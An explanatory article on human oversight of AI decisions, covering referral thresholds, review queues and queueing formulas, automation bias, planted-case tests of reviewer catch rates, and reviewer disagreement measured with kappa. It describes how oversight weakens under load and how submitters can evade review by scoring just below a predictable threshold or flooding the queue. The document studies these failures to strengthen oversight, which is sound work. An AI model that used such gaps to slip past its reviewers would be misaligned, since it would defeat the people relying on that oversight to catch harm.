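# Human review of AI decisions in practice: the effects of queues, reviewer disagreement and changing behaviour

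## How AI decisions reach a human reviewer

In an AI-assisted decision system, an AI system scores, recommends or decides cases, and people check some or all of them. Social media companies use such systems to take down posts, police forces to predict whether a suspect will reoffend, hospitals to read scans, and programmers to supervise software agents that write and run code. The reviewer is the person who checks an output and can accept, change or stop it. The submitter is the person or organisation whose post, claim, application or code is being judged.

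Organisations mostly add human reviewers to guard against the AI's mistakes, and European law requires reviewers for some high-risk uses. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as deliberate monitoring and intervention to mitigate an AI system's risks, and they judge its effectiveness by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, adding a reviewer achieves nothing unless it reduces harm. How much harm reviewers prevent depends on how long cases wait, whether two reviewers would decide the same case alike, and how people change their behaviour once the system is running, none of which can be measured by testing the AI alone.

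### The path of a case

An AI system can use a risk score to decide which cases go to a human reviewer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) gives a rule for the actions of a coding agent, and the same rule can be applied to social media posts or insurance claims. Each action *a* receives a risk score *s(a)* between 0 and 100. If *s(a)* is below the threshold θ, the action goes ahead without human review; otherwise it goes to a reviewer. Sending a case to a reviewer is called a referral, and the share of cases sent is the referral rate. Some systems also block clear violations without human review. According to Meta's *How technology detects violations*, the company automatically removes most violating content on Facebook and Instagram and sends other suspect posts to its review teams.

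Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases another. Turan assigns a penalty of 50 for letting through an action that should have been blocked, 5 for letting through one that needed approval, and 1 for referring a safe one. On a set of 125 deliberately difficult actions, referring almost everything gave the lowest total penalty, which Turan attributes to the 50-to-1 ratio. The calculation also gives the five-hundredth needless referral of the day the same penalty as the first, which is unrealistic for a human team.

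Referred cases join a review queue. Meta ranks posts for review by how severe the harm could be, how quickly the content is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. According to Meta's *How review teams work*, each reviewer has their own queue, posts go to people with the right language and subject knowledge, and reviewers can pass hard cases to specialists. A backlog can therefore build up in one language while reviewers of another have time to spare.

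The reviewer then decides. A decision that departs from the AI's recommendation is an override. A submitter who dislikes the outcome may appeal. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports 165 million appeals through platforms' own complaint systems since the act, the EU's law on online platforms, gave users that right. Platforms reversed 30% of the appealed decisions. Users can also take disputes to Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body, whose *Transparency Report* (2026) says it disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could look at the content. Neither percentage is an error rate for moderation as a whole, because people appeal when they think they have a case, and submitters have no reason to appeal when their harmful posts stay up.

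Finally, the reviewer's decision may become training data. Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* explains that reviewers mark which policy a post violates, and the company uses those labels to improve its algorithms. If a reviewer labels a post wrongly, the next version of the model can learn to make the same mistake. Posts that the software cleared on its own get no new human label unless someone reports them or samples them for review.

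### An invented example

In a hypothetical system that receives 10,000 cases a day, 500 cases are harmful and the AI refers 2,000 for human review.

| | Cases a day | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 10,000 | 500 | 9,500 |
| AI lets through | 8,000 | 50 | 7,950 |
| AI refers | 2,000 | 450 | 1,550 |

The reviewers' catch rate, the share of harmful cases put before them that they stop or correct, is 80%. They stop 360 of the 450 and miss 90. The share of all harmful cases stopped is the share referred multiplied by the catch rate:

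0.90 × 0.80 = 0.72, or 360 of 500.

Even perfect reviewers would stop only 450 of the 500 harmful cases, or 90%, because they cannot recover the 50 that the AI let through.

### Which cases a person sees

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) uses Baum and Laux's distinction between a human in the loop, whose contribution the process needs to produce any output, and a human on the loop, who is outside the normal course of events and can correct the output. In practice, the choice between the two roles often depends on the volume of decisions.

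Some organisations have a person review every case. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in the EU's institutions, describes an example in its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). From 2017 the police in Durham, England, used a tool that sorted suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending, and officers made the final decision on each. In the invented example, reviewing everything would let the team see the 50 harmful cases that were missed. If it still caught 80% of the harmful cases it reviewed, it would stop 400 instead of 360, but it would have five times as much to read, and 95% of that would be harmless.

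The 80% is doubtful too, because the reviewer now sees each case with the AI's verdict attached. Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people overlook problems that the system fails to flag and act on its incorrect advice. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly, but only 45.5% when the suggested rating was wrong. The AI was simulated and gave wrong advice on 12 of 40 images, so the drop is evidence of how much advice can sway an expert, but a poor guide to how often this happens in a clinic. Still, the 50 harmful cases would arrive with a reassuring score, and reviewers would probably catch fewer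 than 80% of them.

Reviewing only referred cases, as Meta does, directs human attention to cases where the AI is unsure or the stakes are high, but reviewers learn nothing about cases below the threshold. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, note that monitoring can also cover selected samples, or begin only when an affected person asks for it. Learning about the missed cases requires sampling, which is slow. A reviewer who read 400 of the 8,000 unreferred cases would find two or three harmful ones on average.

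AI agents carry out a task through a series of actions, and a user may have to approve these one by one. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, describes a Manual mode that asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The user is the reviewer, and their own work waits until they answer. With a single agent, the queue holds only one case, but the user may be interrupted often, perhaps hundreds of times a day. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, in which long unattended runs were still uncommon. Of these systems, 68% ran for at most ten steps before someone intervened.

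Anthropic has since moved most users away from approving actions one by one. In the mode that is now the default for interactive sessions, a second AI model checks actions and blocks risky ones. Approval prompts resume only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, so in effect the system refers very few actions to the user.

### What tests take for granted

Tests of these systems usually use a correct answer in place of the reviewer's decision. Turan identifies two false assumptions behind the testing of agent safeguards: that every action has one true risk label, and that the human is always available and reliable. Turan adds that most research on when a model should hand a case to a person treats that person as unchanging.

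A reviewer may not be available when a case is referred, because cases queue for the same few people and a referral in a busy hour waits behind the others. Reviewers' verdicts can't be assumed correct, because competent reviewers often disagree about the same case and there is no agreed answer to mark them against. Nor can behaviour be assumed constant, because using the system lastingly changes how reviewers check or what submitters send.

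According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares a new model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys the model only once it consistently does better than existing methods. This benchmark is reasonable, but it treats the experienced reviewers' decisions as correct, and the test takes place before people who post scams have encountered the new model and could adapt to it. Meta also monitors models after deployment, when any such adaptation would appear.

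Reviewers adapt to the cases they receive, and submitters adapt to what passes review. A reviewer who has approved harmless cases for months may come to read each one less closely. In the model in *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026), a congested team rationally checks fewer of the AI's outputs. Tiredness also lowers the catch rate, but it is not adaptation if a night's sleep cures it. Among submitters, Meta (2026) cites illicit drug sales and scams as areas where adversaries constantly change tactics. Honest submitters also learn, for instance, which wording gets a claim paid without a query.

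An organisation that tracks only the total number of harmful cases stopped will struggle to tell whether submitters or reviewers have changed their behaviour. In the invented example, if submitters disguise their harmful cases so that the AI refers 400 instead of 450, reviewers who still catch 80% of them stop 320. If submitters don't change but the catch rate falls to 70%, reviewers stop 315. Retraining the reviewers might restore the catch rate, but it would not bring the disguised cases back into the queue.

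### Measuring performance in service

Performance in service means what happens to cases when the AI, the queue and the reviewers operate together. It has three components, and a system can improve on one while getting worse on another.

- **Harm stopped.** In the example this is 360 of 500 cases. A fuller count would weight each case by its severity.
- **Harmless cases wrongly stopped.** If the reviewers also stop 4% of the 1,550 harmless referrals, 62 submitters a day lose a legitimate post or a valid claim.
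- **Harm done while cases wait.** A post that 1,000 people an hour see, and that waits six hours, has had 6,000 views before a reviewer removes it. It still counts among the 360.

The EDPS gives a starker example of harm before review, in which police arrest and search people picked out by a system, then release them after a human has looked at the result. *SARC* (2026), a design framework for AI agents, bases the acceptable wait on the reversibility window, the time within which someone can still undo an action without mounting cost. If no reviewer can respond within that window, the framework requires the system to refuse the action. Holding or refusing cases prevents harm during the wait, but it also delays people who submit harmless cases.

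A model's accuracy does not measure how much harm it stops or how much work it leaves for reviewers. If a referral counts as the AI's verdict that a case is harmful, the AI in the example is right about 450 harmful and 7,950 harmless cases, which makes it 84% accurate. A model that let everything through would be 95% accurate but stop no harm. Models with similar accuracy can also need very different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites two systems 0.3 percentage points apart in accuracy that needed human review of 39.2% and 29.6% of cases to reach the same reliability. On 10,000 cases a day, that is a difference of 960 reviews. Bartolucci and Vivo make the more general point that benchmarks test a model in isolation, while delay depends on review time, the errors that remain after review, and the work those errors create when they come back.

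A low override rate may mean that the AI is good or that nobody is checking, so *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) pairs the override rate with the AI's measured error rate. Overriding 2% of outputs looks alarming if the AI is wrong 10% of the time. It looks about right if the AI is wrong 2% of the time, although the reviewers may still have overridden the wrong outputs.

Approval rates have the same defect. The reviewers in the example stop 422 referred cases (360 harmful and 62 harmless) and approve the other 1,578, or 79%. A team that stopped 422 cases at random would have the same approval rate but catch only about 95 harmful cases. Real approval rates are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company suspects reflexive clicking, but it also thinks most of the prompts were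 for safe, routine commands, which a careful user would approve.

Measuring the catch rate requires cases where the right answer is already known. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends inserting known-bad outputs into the approval stream and counting how many the reviewers catch. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid testers, showing each one a plainly dangerous command partway through a coding session. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command, a rate nobody could have inferred from the 97%. The testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result in support of replacing the prompts.

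Planted cases measure only the catch rate. To measure delay, an organisation needs to record when each case arrived and when someone decided it. To find wrongly stopped cases, it needs to re-examine what reviewers rejected, which is harder in some fields than in others. Turan points out that the truth about a suspected bank fraud usually comes out, so an organisation can check decisions against it later. For a borderline post, there may be only another reviewer's opinion to check against.

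## What queueing models predict about review under load

### Utilisation

Utilisation is the review work that arrives in a day divided by the review work the team can do in a day. In the invented example, the AI refers 2,000 cases a day. If a review takes 3 minutes on average, those cases need 100 hours of reviewer time. Twenty reviewers who each spend six hours a day on reviews supply 120 hours, so utilisation is 100/120, or 83%.

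If referrals rise by 25%, to 2,500 a day, reviewing them takes 125 hours a day. The team is then 5 hours short, so the backlog grows by 100 cases a day. After 20 working days, 2,000 cases are waiting, and a new case waits most of a working day. The reviewers could prevent this by cutting the average review from 3 minutes to 2.88. Nobody would notice a cut of seven seconds per case, so a mild overload may appear only as a lower catch rate and not as a backlog. The organisation will not see the lower catch rate unless it plants cases with known answers.

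Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the limit as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs, L is the reviewer time each output needs, and C is the available reviewer time. Naito works out how long a team can stay within this limit if load grows by a fixed percentage a year while hiring adds a fixed number of hours. Load always overtakes capacity eventually. With no hiring, the time left is ln(s)/ln(1 + g) years, where s is capacity divided by current load and g is the yearly growth in load. The example team has s = 1.2, so at 30% growth it has about eight months. Doubling the team would add 2.6 years, while halving the growth rate would roughly double whatever time is left.

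Naito therefore proposes a cap on the load that enters review, with a slower route for submissions above the cap. This protects the reviewers, but people whose submissions take the slower route still have to wait. The growth rates are assumptions, and the argument fails if the organisation can expand its team each year by at least the same percentage as the load grows.

### Waiting below full capacity

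Cases wait even when the team has time to spare, because several can arrive at once and some reviews run long. Bartolucci and Vivo calculate the average wait with the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, a result from the 1930s for a single server and cases that arrive at random:

Wq = λq / (2C(C − λm))

- Wq is the average time a case waits before anyone starts on it.
- λ is the average number of cases that arrive per hour.
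- m is the average reviewer time a case needs, in hours.
- q is the average of the square of that time, known as the second moment. A few very long cases raise it a great deal.
- C is the reviewer time the team supplies per hour of clock time.

Utilisation, written ρ, is λm/C. The formula can then be split into three factors:

Wq = ρ/(1 − ρ) × (1 + c²)/2 × m/C

The congestion factor, ρ/(1 − ρ), is 5 at 83% utilisation, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. The example team would reach 95% with 2,280 referrals a day, so 14% more work makes the wait almost four times as long. In the middle factor, c² is the variance of review times divided by the square of their mean, so it is 0 if every review takes the same time. Variation lengthens the wait because a new case is more likely to arrive during a long review than a short one, and a long review also takes longer to finish.

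### Teams, separate queues and busy hours

The formula treats a team as one fast reviewer, so twenty people who each take 3 minutes per case become one person who takes 9 seconds. This overstates the wait before review. With a real team, a case waits only when all twenty people are busy, which happens less often than the 83% of the time that the single reviewer would be busy. The formula also understates the review time, which is still 3 minutes.

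Erlang C, a formula familiar from call-centre planning, corrects the wait by calculating the probability P that all N reviewers are busy. Xiao (2026), in *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation*, uses it for a pool of doctors. If each reviewer can finish μ cases an hour, then

P = A / (A + S) and Wq = P / (Nμ − λ),

where A = (Nρ)^N / (N!(1 − ρ)), and S is the sum of (Nρ)^k / k! for k from 0 to N − 1. The formula assumes that review times vary exponentially, with many short reviews and a few long ones (c² = 1). For the example team P is 34% and the average wait is 18 seconds, against 45 seconds if the team is treated as one reviewer. At 95% utilisation the two figures are 136 and 171 seconds. They draw closer because a nearly saturated team rarely has anyone free.

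These waits are short because the twenty reviewers share one queue. If each reviewer has a separate queue and cases cannot move between them, the average wait at 83% utilisation is 15 minutes. Splitting a team by language or specialism also lengthens waits, but by less.

Small teams also do worse than large ones at the same utilisation. In Xiao's example, 50 patients an hour consult an online service. A doctor can see 12 patients an hour by quickly confirming the AI's advice, or 6 by making an independent diagnosis. Five doctors who confirm advice are busy 83% of the time, like the example team, but 62% of patients have to wait, and the average wait across all patients is almost four minutes. If the five diagnosed independently, they could see only 30 patients an hour, and the service would need at least nine doctors to keep up. Xiao chose these rates for illustration, but a service that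 sets its staffing by how fast doctors can confirm advice will have too few doctors if they start to question it.

Uneven arrivals are a more common reason for long waits. Suppose 600 of the example's referrals arrive in each of the first two hours of the shift and 200 in each of the remaining four. The team can clear 400 an hour. After two hours, 400 cases are waiting and the next one to arrive waits an hour, although utilisation over the whole shift is 83%.

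Bartolucci and Vivo use Kingman's approximation for arrivals that cluster irregularly. It replaces (1 + c²)/2 with (c_a² + c²)/2, where c_a² measures the variation in the gaps between arrivals and equals 1 when cases arrive at random. If c² is 1, raising c_a² from 1 to 3 doubles the wait. The approximation is most accurate close to full utilisation.

A wait matters when it outlasts the time in which someone can still undo the action, which is the limit that *SARC* sets. A wait of 136 seconds is harmless for an insurance claim but too long for a payment that the bank can recall for only a minute, even though the team is keeping up with its work.

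### Errors that return as work

An AI system can shorten the average task and still lengthen the queue. Bartolucci and Vivo call this the variance wedge. In their model, checking an AI draft takes less time than doing the task by hand, but the reviewer misses some errors, which return as repair work.

Suppose a team has C = 1, so it supplies one hour of attention per hour. A manual task takes 1 hour on average and has a second moment of 1.25. An AI-assisted task takes 0.2 hours to review, and 5% of these tasks return for another 6 hours of work, so the mean is 0.2 + 0.05 × 6 = 0.5 hours and the second moment is 0.95 × 0.2² + 0.05 × 6.2² = 1.96.

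| | Manual | AI-assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation at 0.5 tasks an hour | 50% | 25% |
| Average wait at 0.5 tasks an hour | 0.625 hours | 0.653 hours |
| Utilisation at 0.8 tasks an hour | 80% | 40% |
| Average wait at 0.8 tasks an hour | 2.5 hours | 1.31 hours |

At 0.5 tasks an hour the manual team has spare capacity, so halving the average task time shortens the queue only a little. The occasional six-hour repair adds more delay than this saves, because every task that arrives during it has to wait. At 0.8 tasks an hour the manual team is close to its limit, and halving the task time cuts the congestion factor from 4 to 0.67, which outweighs the delay from repairs. The two waits are equal at about 0.53 tasks an hour.

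In this example, at 0.5 tasks an hour, the wait grows by less than two minutes while the task itself takes half an hour less, so the average task still finishes sooner. The wait grows more in Bartolucci and Vivo's own example, where AI reduces the mean task time only from 1 hour to 0.85 hours. At 0.6 tasks an hour, the wait grows by 0.17 hours, slightly more than the 0.15 hours saved.

The formula also assumes that the team repairs each task immediately after reviewing it. If repairs come back later as separate jobs, the AI-assisted wait at 0.5 tasks an hour is about 0.61 hours, just below the manual figure. An organisation would therefore need to know when repairs come back as well as how long they take.

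If tasks are interchangeable and review effort is fixed, the wait is shortest when either all tasks or none go through the AI. If sending a few more tasks to the AI shortens the queue, sending all of them shortens it further. But real tasks differ, and an organisation that can tell which ones the AI handles badly has good reason to keep those manual.

A team that is already overloaded has a more basic problem, since its queue grows without limit. AI can stabilise the queue only if it reduces the total attention each task needs, counting both review and expected repairs. With 1.2 tasks an hour, the manual team in the example needs 1.2 hours of attention per hour and has only 1. Each task moved to the AI saves half an hour, so the team must move more than a third of them:

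(1.2 − 1) / (1.2 × (1 − 0.5)) = 0.33

At exactly a third, the team would be fully utilised and the wait would still grow without limit. If 15% of AI-assisted tasks returned instead of 5%, the average would be 0.2 + 0.15 × 6 = 1.1 hours, and every task moved to the AI would make the overload worse. The calculation includes the time spent on repairs but not the time the AI takes to produce a draft. An organisation that leaves repairs to customers or another department will think it has gained capacity when it has only moved the work.

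### Why a busy reviewer checks fewer outputs

In the models so far, each review takes as long as it needs. Bartolucci and Vivo also let the reviewer choose how long to spend on an AI draft after a quick look at how risky it seems. Spending longer lowers the chance that an error escapes but delays every case still waiting. The reviewer usually catches the most obvious errors in the first few minutes and catches less with each further minute. A sensible reviewer stops when another minute of checking would prevent less harm than the extra delay would cause.

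Some drafts do not justify even the first minute. Let π be the probability that the draft contains an error, K the loss if the error escapes, v the rate at which checking removes risk, and d the cost of holding up the queue for an hour. Checking begins to reduce the expected loss at a rate of vKπ per hour, so it is worthwhile only if vKπ is greater than d. The reviewer should therefore pass any draft with an error probability below

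d / (vK).

With v = 2 and K = 10, the threshold is 5% in the quiet period, when the penalty per hour of delay (d) is 1, and 20% in the busy period, when it is 4. Drafts above the threshold also get less attention when the queue is long. The best time to spend on one is ln(vKπ/d)/v hours, where π is the chance of an error. If π is 40%, that is 62 minutes in the quiet period and 21 in the busy one.

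In the full model, the penalty for delay depends on the queue. Riskier drafts need more checking and create more repairs, which lengthens the queue and raises the threshold for checking a draft. When Bartolucci and Vivo shifted the mix towards riskier drafts in a numerical example, the threshold rose from 11% to 33%, so reviewers passed more drafts unchecked as errors became more common. Utilisation rose only from 50% to 62%, which shows that this can happen even when the team is not near its limit. The result requires some conditions on the model, and the threshold need not always rise with load.

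This explanation differs from automation bias because the reviewer judges the risk correctly and still skips the check. Skipping the check is rational only if K includes all the harm an error does. A manager who praises short queues and never tells reviewers about the errors they missed is in effect raising d and lowering K. The model cannot show whether real reviewers behave this way, so experiments are needed to find out.

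### Referring fewer cases when the queue is long

An organisation can make the same trade-off earlier, when it decides which cases to refer. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, propose that a platform refer a post when the expected loss from not reviewing it exceeds the delay that the review would impose on other posts. In their rule, the platform refers a post if

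β × r × ℓ ≥ Q.

Here r is the expected loss per hour if the AI's decision stands, and ℓ is the number of hours people will keep seeing the post. Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting, used as a proxy for the delay. The constant β sets how long a queue the platform will accept to avoid mistakes.

The loss r is highest for posts where the AI's decision is most likely to cause a loss, and these are not necessarily the posts most likely to be harmful. Suppose each wrong decision causes a loss of 1 an hour. If 95% of posts of some type are harmful, the AI removes them all and is wrong 5% of the time, so r is 0.05. If half are harmful, r is 0.5 whatever the AI does. With a life of 100 hours and β = 0.1, the platform refers a post of the uncertain type when five or fewer posts are waiting, but refers a post of the mostly harmful type only when no posts are waiting.

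A fixed threshold cannot respond in this way. In the example where 600 cases arrive in each of the first two hours, it refers too many in the morning and leaves reviewers idle in the afternoon. Lykouris and Weng simulated a similar problem with varying staffing. Reviewers could finish 0.45 posts a period for 4,000 of every 5,000 periods and 0.1 for the other 1,000, an average of 0.38. One type of post arrived at 0.2 a period and another at 0.4. Referring only the first type left more than half the capacity unused when staffing was high and built up a backlog when it was low. Referring only the second type gave reviewers more posts than they could finish on average.

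The queue-based rule's loss was close to that of an idealised benchmark with no review delays. Every fixed policy did worse, as did a policy that followed the known changes in arrivals and staffing but ignored the actual length of the queue. In this simulation, the platform already knew how much loss each type of post was likely to cause. The rule also depends on how long a post will attract viewers, which is hard to predict for posts that may go viral.

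Wang and Rachev (2026) reach a similar rule in *Operating Imperfect AI* for several reviewers and an AI whose reliability changes. The organisation should refer a case if the expected cost of leaving it to the AI is at least the cost of a review plus the long-run cost of adding one more case to the queue. This queueing cost grows with the backlog, so the best referral threshold rises or stays level as more cases wait. Two identical posts may then be treated differently because one arrived at a busy time. Neither model includes a cost for this unequal treatment, though a submitter might consider it one.

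When the AI becomes less reliable, its mistakes do more harm, which is a reason to lower the threshold and refer more cases. But the organisation can also expect a longer queue in the coming days, which is a reason to raise the threshold and save reviewers for the worst cases. Wang and Rachev prove that if the first effect is always larger, the threshold should fall or stay the same. They assume, rather than derive, that this condition holds for high-stakes work.

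Queueing models also show that changing the referral rule cannot always make up for a shortage of reviewers. Suppose safety requires the example team to review at least 2,000 cases a day when the AI is reliable and 4,000 when it is not. The team can review 2,400. If the AI is unreliable on 10% of days, the requirement averages 2,200 a day and the team can keep up in the long run. Five unreliable days in a row would still leave 8,000 cases waiting, and with capacity for 400 extra reviews a day, the team would need 20 reliable days to clear them. If the AI is unreliable on 25% of days, the requirement averages 2,500 a day. No referral threshold can then meet the safety requirement and stop the backlog from growing over time, so the organisation has to hire reviewers or accept fewer cases.

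### Cases that never get a label

Referral decisions also determine what the AI can learn. In the invented example, 450 of the 2,000 referred cases (22.5%) are harmful, compared with 5% of all cases. If a model were retrained only on reviewers' labels, harmful cases would be more than four times as common in its training data as they are overall. Correcting for the overall rate would help, but there would still be no labels for the kinds of case that the AI never refers.

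Lykouris and Weng construct an example in which the gap never closes. Half of the text posts and 95% of the videos are harmful, but people see a text post for 96 times as long as a video. The platform has information about text posts but no labels for videos. It uses a standard learning method that assumes reviewing an unfamiliar type will be as useful as the evidence allows. Text posts, with their longer life, still build up a much longer queue. Reviewers always work on the type with the longest queue, so they almost certainly never reach a video. Without labels, the AI keeps estimating that videos are neither harmful nor harmless on balance, and leaves them all up.

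The method fails because it counts only the benefit of correcting the post under review, and not the benefit of using the new label to classify later posts correctly. Lykouris and Weng add a second queue for types of post that the AI cannot yet classify with confidence. This queue holds at most one post, which reviewers always take first. In a simulation of 100,000 periods, with videos lasting a tenth as long as text posts, the original method again produced no video reviews, while the revised one learned early that videos were usually harmful.

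The original mistake did the most harm when videos lasted for an intermediate time. If people saw them only briefly, leaving them up did little harm. If they lasted almost as long as text posts, the original method began to refer them for review too.

### The order of review

Reviewers also need a rule for which waiting case to take next. The simplest is first come, first served, which treats submitters alike. But it can waste reviews when most of the harm occurs soon after a case arises. Lykouris and Weng show this with a platform that sends every post to a team that can review only half of them. The queue grows until the team is reviewing posts that nobody is looking at any more.

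Reviewing the riskiest cases first shortens the wait where delay does most harm, but it does not create more reviewer time. In the example with separate queues, the average wait for one reviewer's cases is 15 minutes. If a fifth of those cases are urgent and always go first, standard queueing theory predicts an average wait of 3 minutes for them and 18 for the others. The average over all cases is still 15. At 95% utilisation, urgent cases wait about three and a half minutes and the others 70. Because the wait for urgent cases barely changes, a manager who tracks only that figure will not see the queue getting worse.

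Above full utilisation, low-priority cases may never be reviewed. When the example team receives 2,500 referrals a day and can review 2,400, the 100 left over each day all come from the bottom of the ranking. If the AI has already published those posts, the harmful ones stay up. If it holds cases for review, their submitters wait indefinitely, even when their claims or posts are harmless. A low score given in error is then very hard to correct, because no reviewer opens the case.

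Ranking cases by risk alone also ignores how long each one takes to review. If harm builds up at a steady rate while a case waits, total harm is lowest when reviewers take cases in order of harm per hour of waiting divided by review time, highest first. A post that does half as much harm per hour as another should still go first if it takes less than half as long to review.

Lykouris and Weng combine the two approaches. Reviewers choose the type with the highest product of queue length and review speed, then take the oldest post of that type. A neglected type's queue eventually grows long enough for reviewers to choose it, which protects low-priority cases better than a strict ranking does. The videos in their example were missed because too few were ever waiting. A platform that ranks strictly by risk can get some of this protection by raising a case's priority as it waits, or by reserving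 a few hours a day for the lowest-ranked cases.

### What the models leave out

Lykouris and Weng assume that a reviewer always discovers the true cost of a post, and Wang and Rachev assume that human review is perfect and constant. The example team's reviewers catch only 80% of harmful cases, which would violate both assumptions. A referral then prevents less harm than it would with perfect review, so fewer cases are worth the delay. Where reviewers disagree, there may be no single true cost to discover. Wang and Rachev suggest adding fatigue to their model, since a growing backlog could make reviewers slower or less accurate.

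Bartolucci and Vivo allow for missed errors but treat the whole team as one pool of attention. In many organisations, junior staff handle routine cases and pass the difficult ones to a few senior colleagues. AI could reduce the junior staff's workload while overloading the senior staff, even though the average utilisation of the two groups would look healthy.

Queueing models also usually fix the number of arrivals in advance. In practice, people who wait too long may give up, or they may resend the request and lengthen the queue. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that busy periods often bring harder cases, as with urgent legal work or the end of a financial quarter. Their formulas treat the number of cases and how hard the cases are as unrelated, which probably makes the predictions for busy periods too optimistic.

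A published or predictable threshold also lets people evade review by aiming just below it. If the threshold rose with the backlog, they would have a reason to flood the queue first. Bartolucci and Vivo suggest checking some low-risk cases at random, although this uses reviewer time on cases that are mostly harmless.

None of the numerical examples uses measurements from a working review team. Arrival rates and average review times are easy enough to collect, but the second moment is much harder because it depends on rare, very long repairs. In the example with a six-hour repair for 5% of tasks, a log of 20 tasks has a 36% chance of containing no repair. Every AI-assisted task would then appear to take 12 minutes, when the true average is 30.

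## What disagreement between reviewers does to decisions

The queueing models count a case as settled once one person has reviewed it. If another reviewer would have decided differently, the outcome depends on who happened to be free. In *Noise*, Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016) note that many organisations assign cases to professionals arbitrarily and still expect them to treat identical cases alike.

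### Measuring disagreement with kappa

In the invented example, two reviewers now read all 2,000 referred cases without seeing each other's verdicts. Each stops 80% of the 450 harmful cases and 10% of the 1,550 harmless ones, rather than the 4% assumed earlier. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that exactly one of them stops a harmful case is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. For a harmless case it is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%.

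| | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop the case | 288 | 16 | 304 |
| Only one stops it | 144 | 279 | 423 |
| Neither stops it | 18 | 1,255 | 1,273 |

The two reviewers disagree on 423 cases, or 21%. Luck matters more among the cases that are stopped. Each reviewer stops 515, and the other would have let 41% of those through. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS found a similar pattern in 2021, when two committees separately judged the same 882 papers. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on only 23% of papers, but a rerun would have replaced about half of the accepted ones.

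Two reviewers who decided at random would still agree on many cases. Kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two reviewers agree on 78.9% of cases. Each stops 25.75%, so by chance they would agree on 61.8% (0.2575² where both stop the case, plus 0.7425² where both pass it). Kappa is therefore (0.789 − 0.618) / (1 − 0.618), or about 0.45, which is moderate agreement on a widely used scale. This is not unusual for judgements about online posts. In *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), three people per language judged whether Reddit comments might be toxic, and kappa ranged from 0.32 to 0.60 across six languages.

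Kappa also depends on how common harmful cases are. If the same two reviewers were just as accurate on all 10,000 cases, of which 5% are harmful, they would disagree slightly less often (18.7%), but kappa would fall to 0.20. An organisation therefore can't use kappa to compare two teams whose cases differ.

### Slips, strictness and contested cases

The same kappa can have very different causes. One is the slip, a decision that the reviewer would not repeat on another day, perhaps made because they were tired or misread the case. Sibony and Sunstein call this occasion noise in *Noise*, a summary of their book with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Occasion noise can be large even among experts. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), experts marked errors in descriptions of video clips and later marked some of the same descriptions again. For the more common types of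 error, kappa between an expert's two passes ranged from 0.19 to 0.66.

Slips are unfair to the individual submitter, but they do not consistently favour anyone. In training data they act as random errors, which partly cancel out if several people label each case. Detecting them requires showing a reviewer the same case twice, which researchers rarely do. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 language-processing papers reported such a check.

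Reviewers differ in strictness, meaning that some consistently stop cases more readily than others. Turan had a language model play three reviewers and label the 125 coding-agent actions. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 safe and the "cautious" one 45, and kappa for all three was 0.52. Because the reviewers were simulated, these figures illustrate strictness but do not measure it in people. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) reports agreement among human annotators of between 0.22 and 0.75 on a measure similar to kappa. The task and guidelines were the same throughout, and agreement varied mainly with which annotators worked together.

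A strict reviewer is predictably too harsh on everyone whose case they receive. If the strictest reviewer handles all the posts in one language, an AI trained on those decisions can also learn to rate posts in that language as more harmful. Collecting more labels from the same reviewer will not correct this, but comparing reviewers on a common set of cases will reveal the difference in strictness.

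Contested cases have no agreed right answer. Reviewers may each be consistent and equally strict overall, yet object to different posts because they read them differently or hold different values. Sibony and Sunstein describe a related source of variation, pattern noise, in which two judges would rank the same ten offenders differently, and say it is often the largest source of noise. Someone must choose a standard before calling one reviewer's decision on a contested case an error. Collecting more labels will give a better estimate of how opinion divides, but it will not show which reviewer is right.

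Schouten and colleagues tried to separate these causes by having annotators revisit their disagreements about 47 English comments. The annotators had originally agreed unanimously on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected slips and accepted different answers that were both true, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were differences of perspective. The annotators were judging their own work, and the sample probably contained fewer contested cases than usual because it included only comments whose toxicity they had already agreed on.

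*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) separates the causes of disagreement statistically. The apparent cause depends heavily on what counts as a correct answer. The data came from four people who labelled whether one sentence followed from another, then judged their own and each other's labels two months later. When any departure from the consensus counted as an error, differences between items mattered most, with a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale, compared with 0.30 for differences between people. When a label counted as an error only if the person who gave it later rejected it, the standard deviation was 1.19 for people and close to zero for items.

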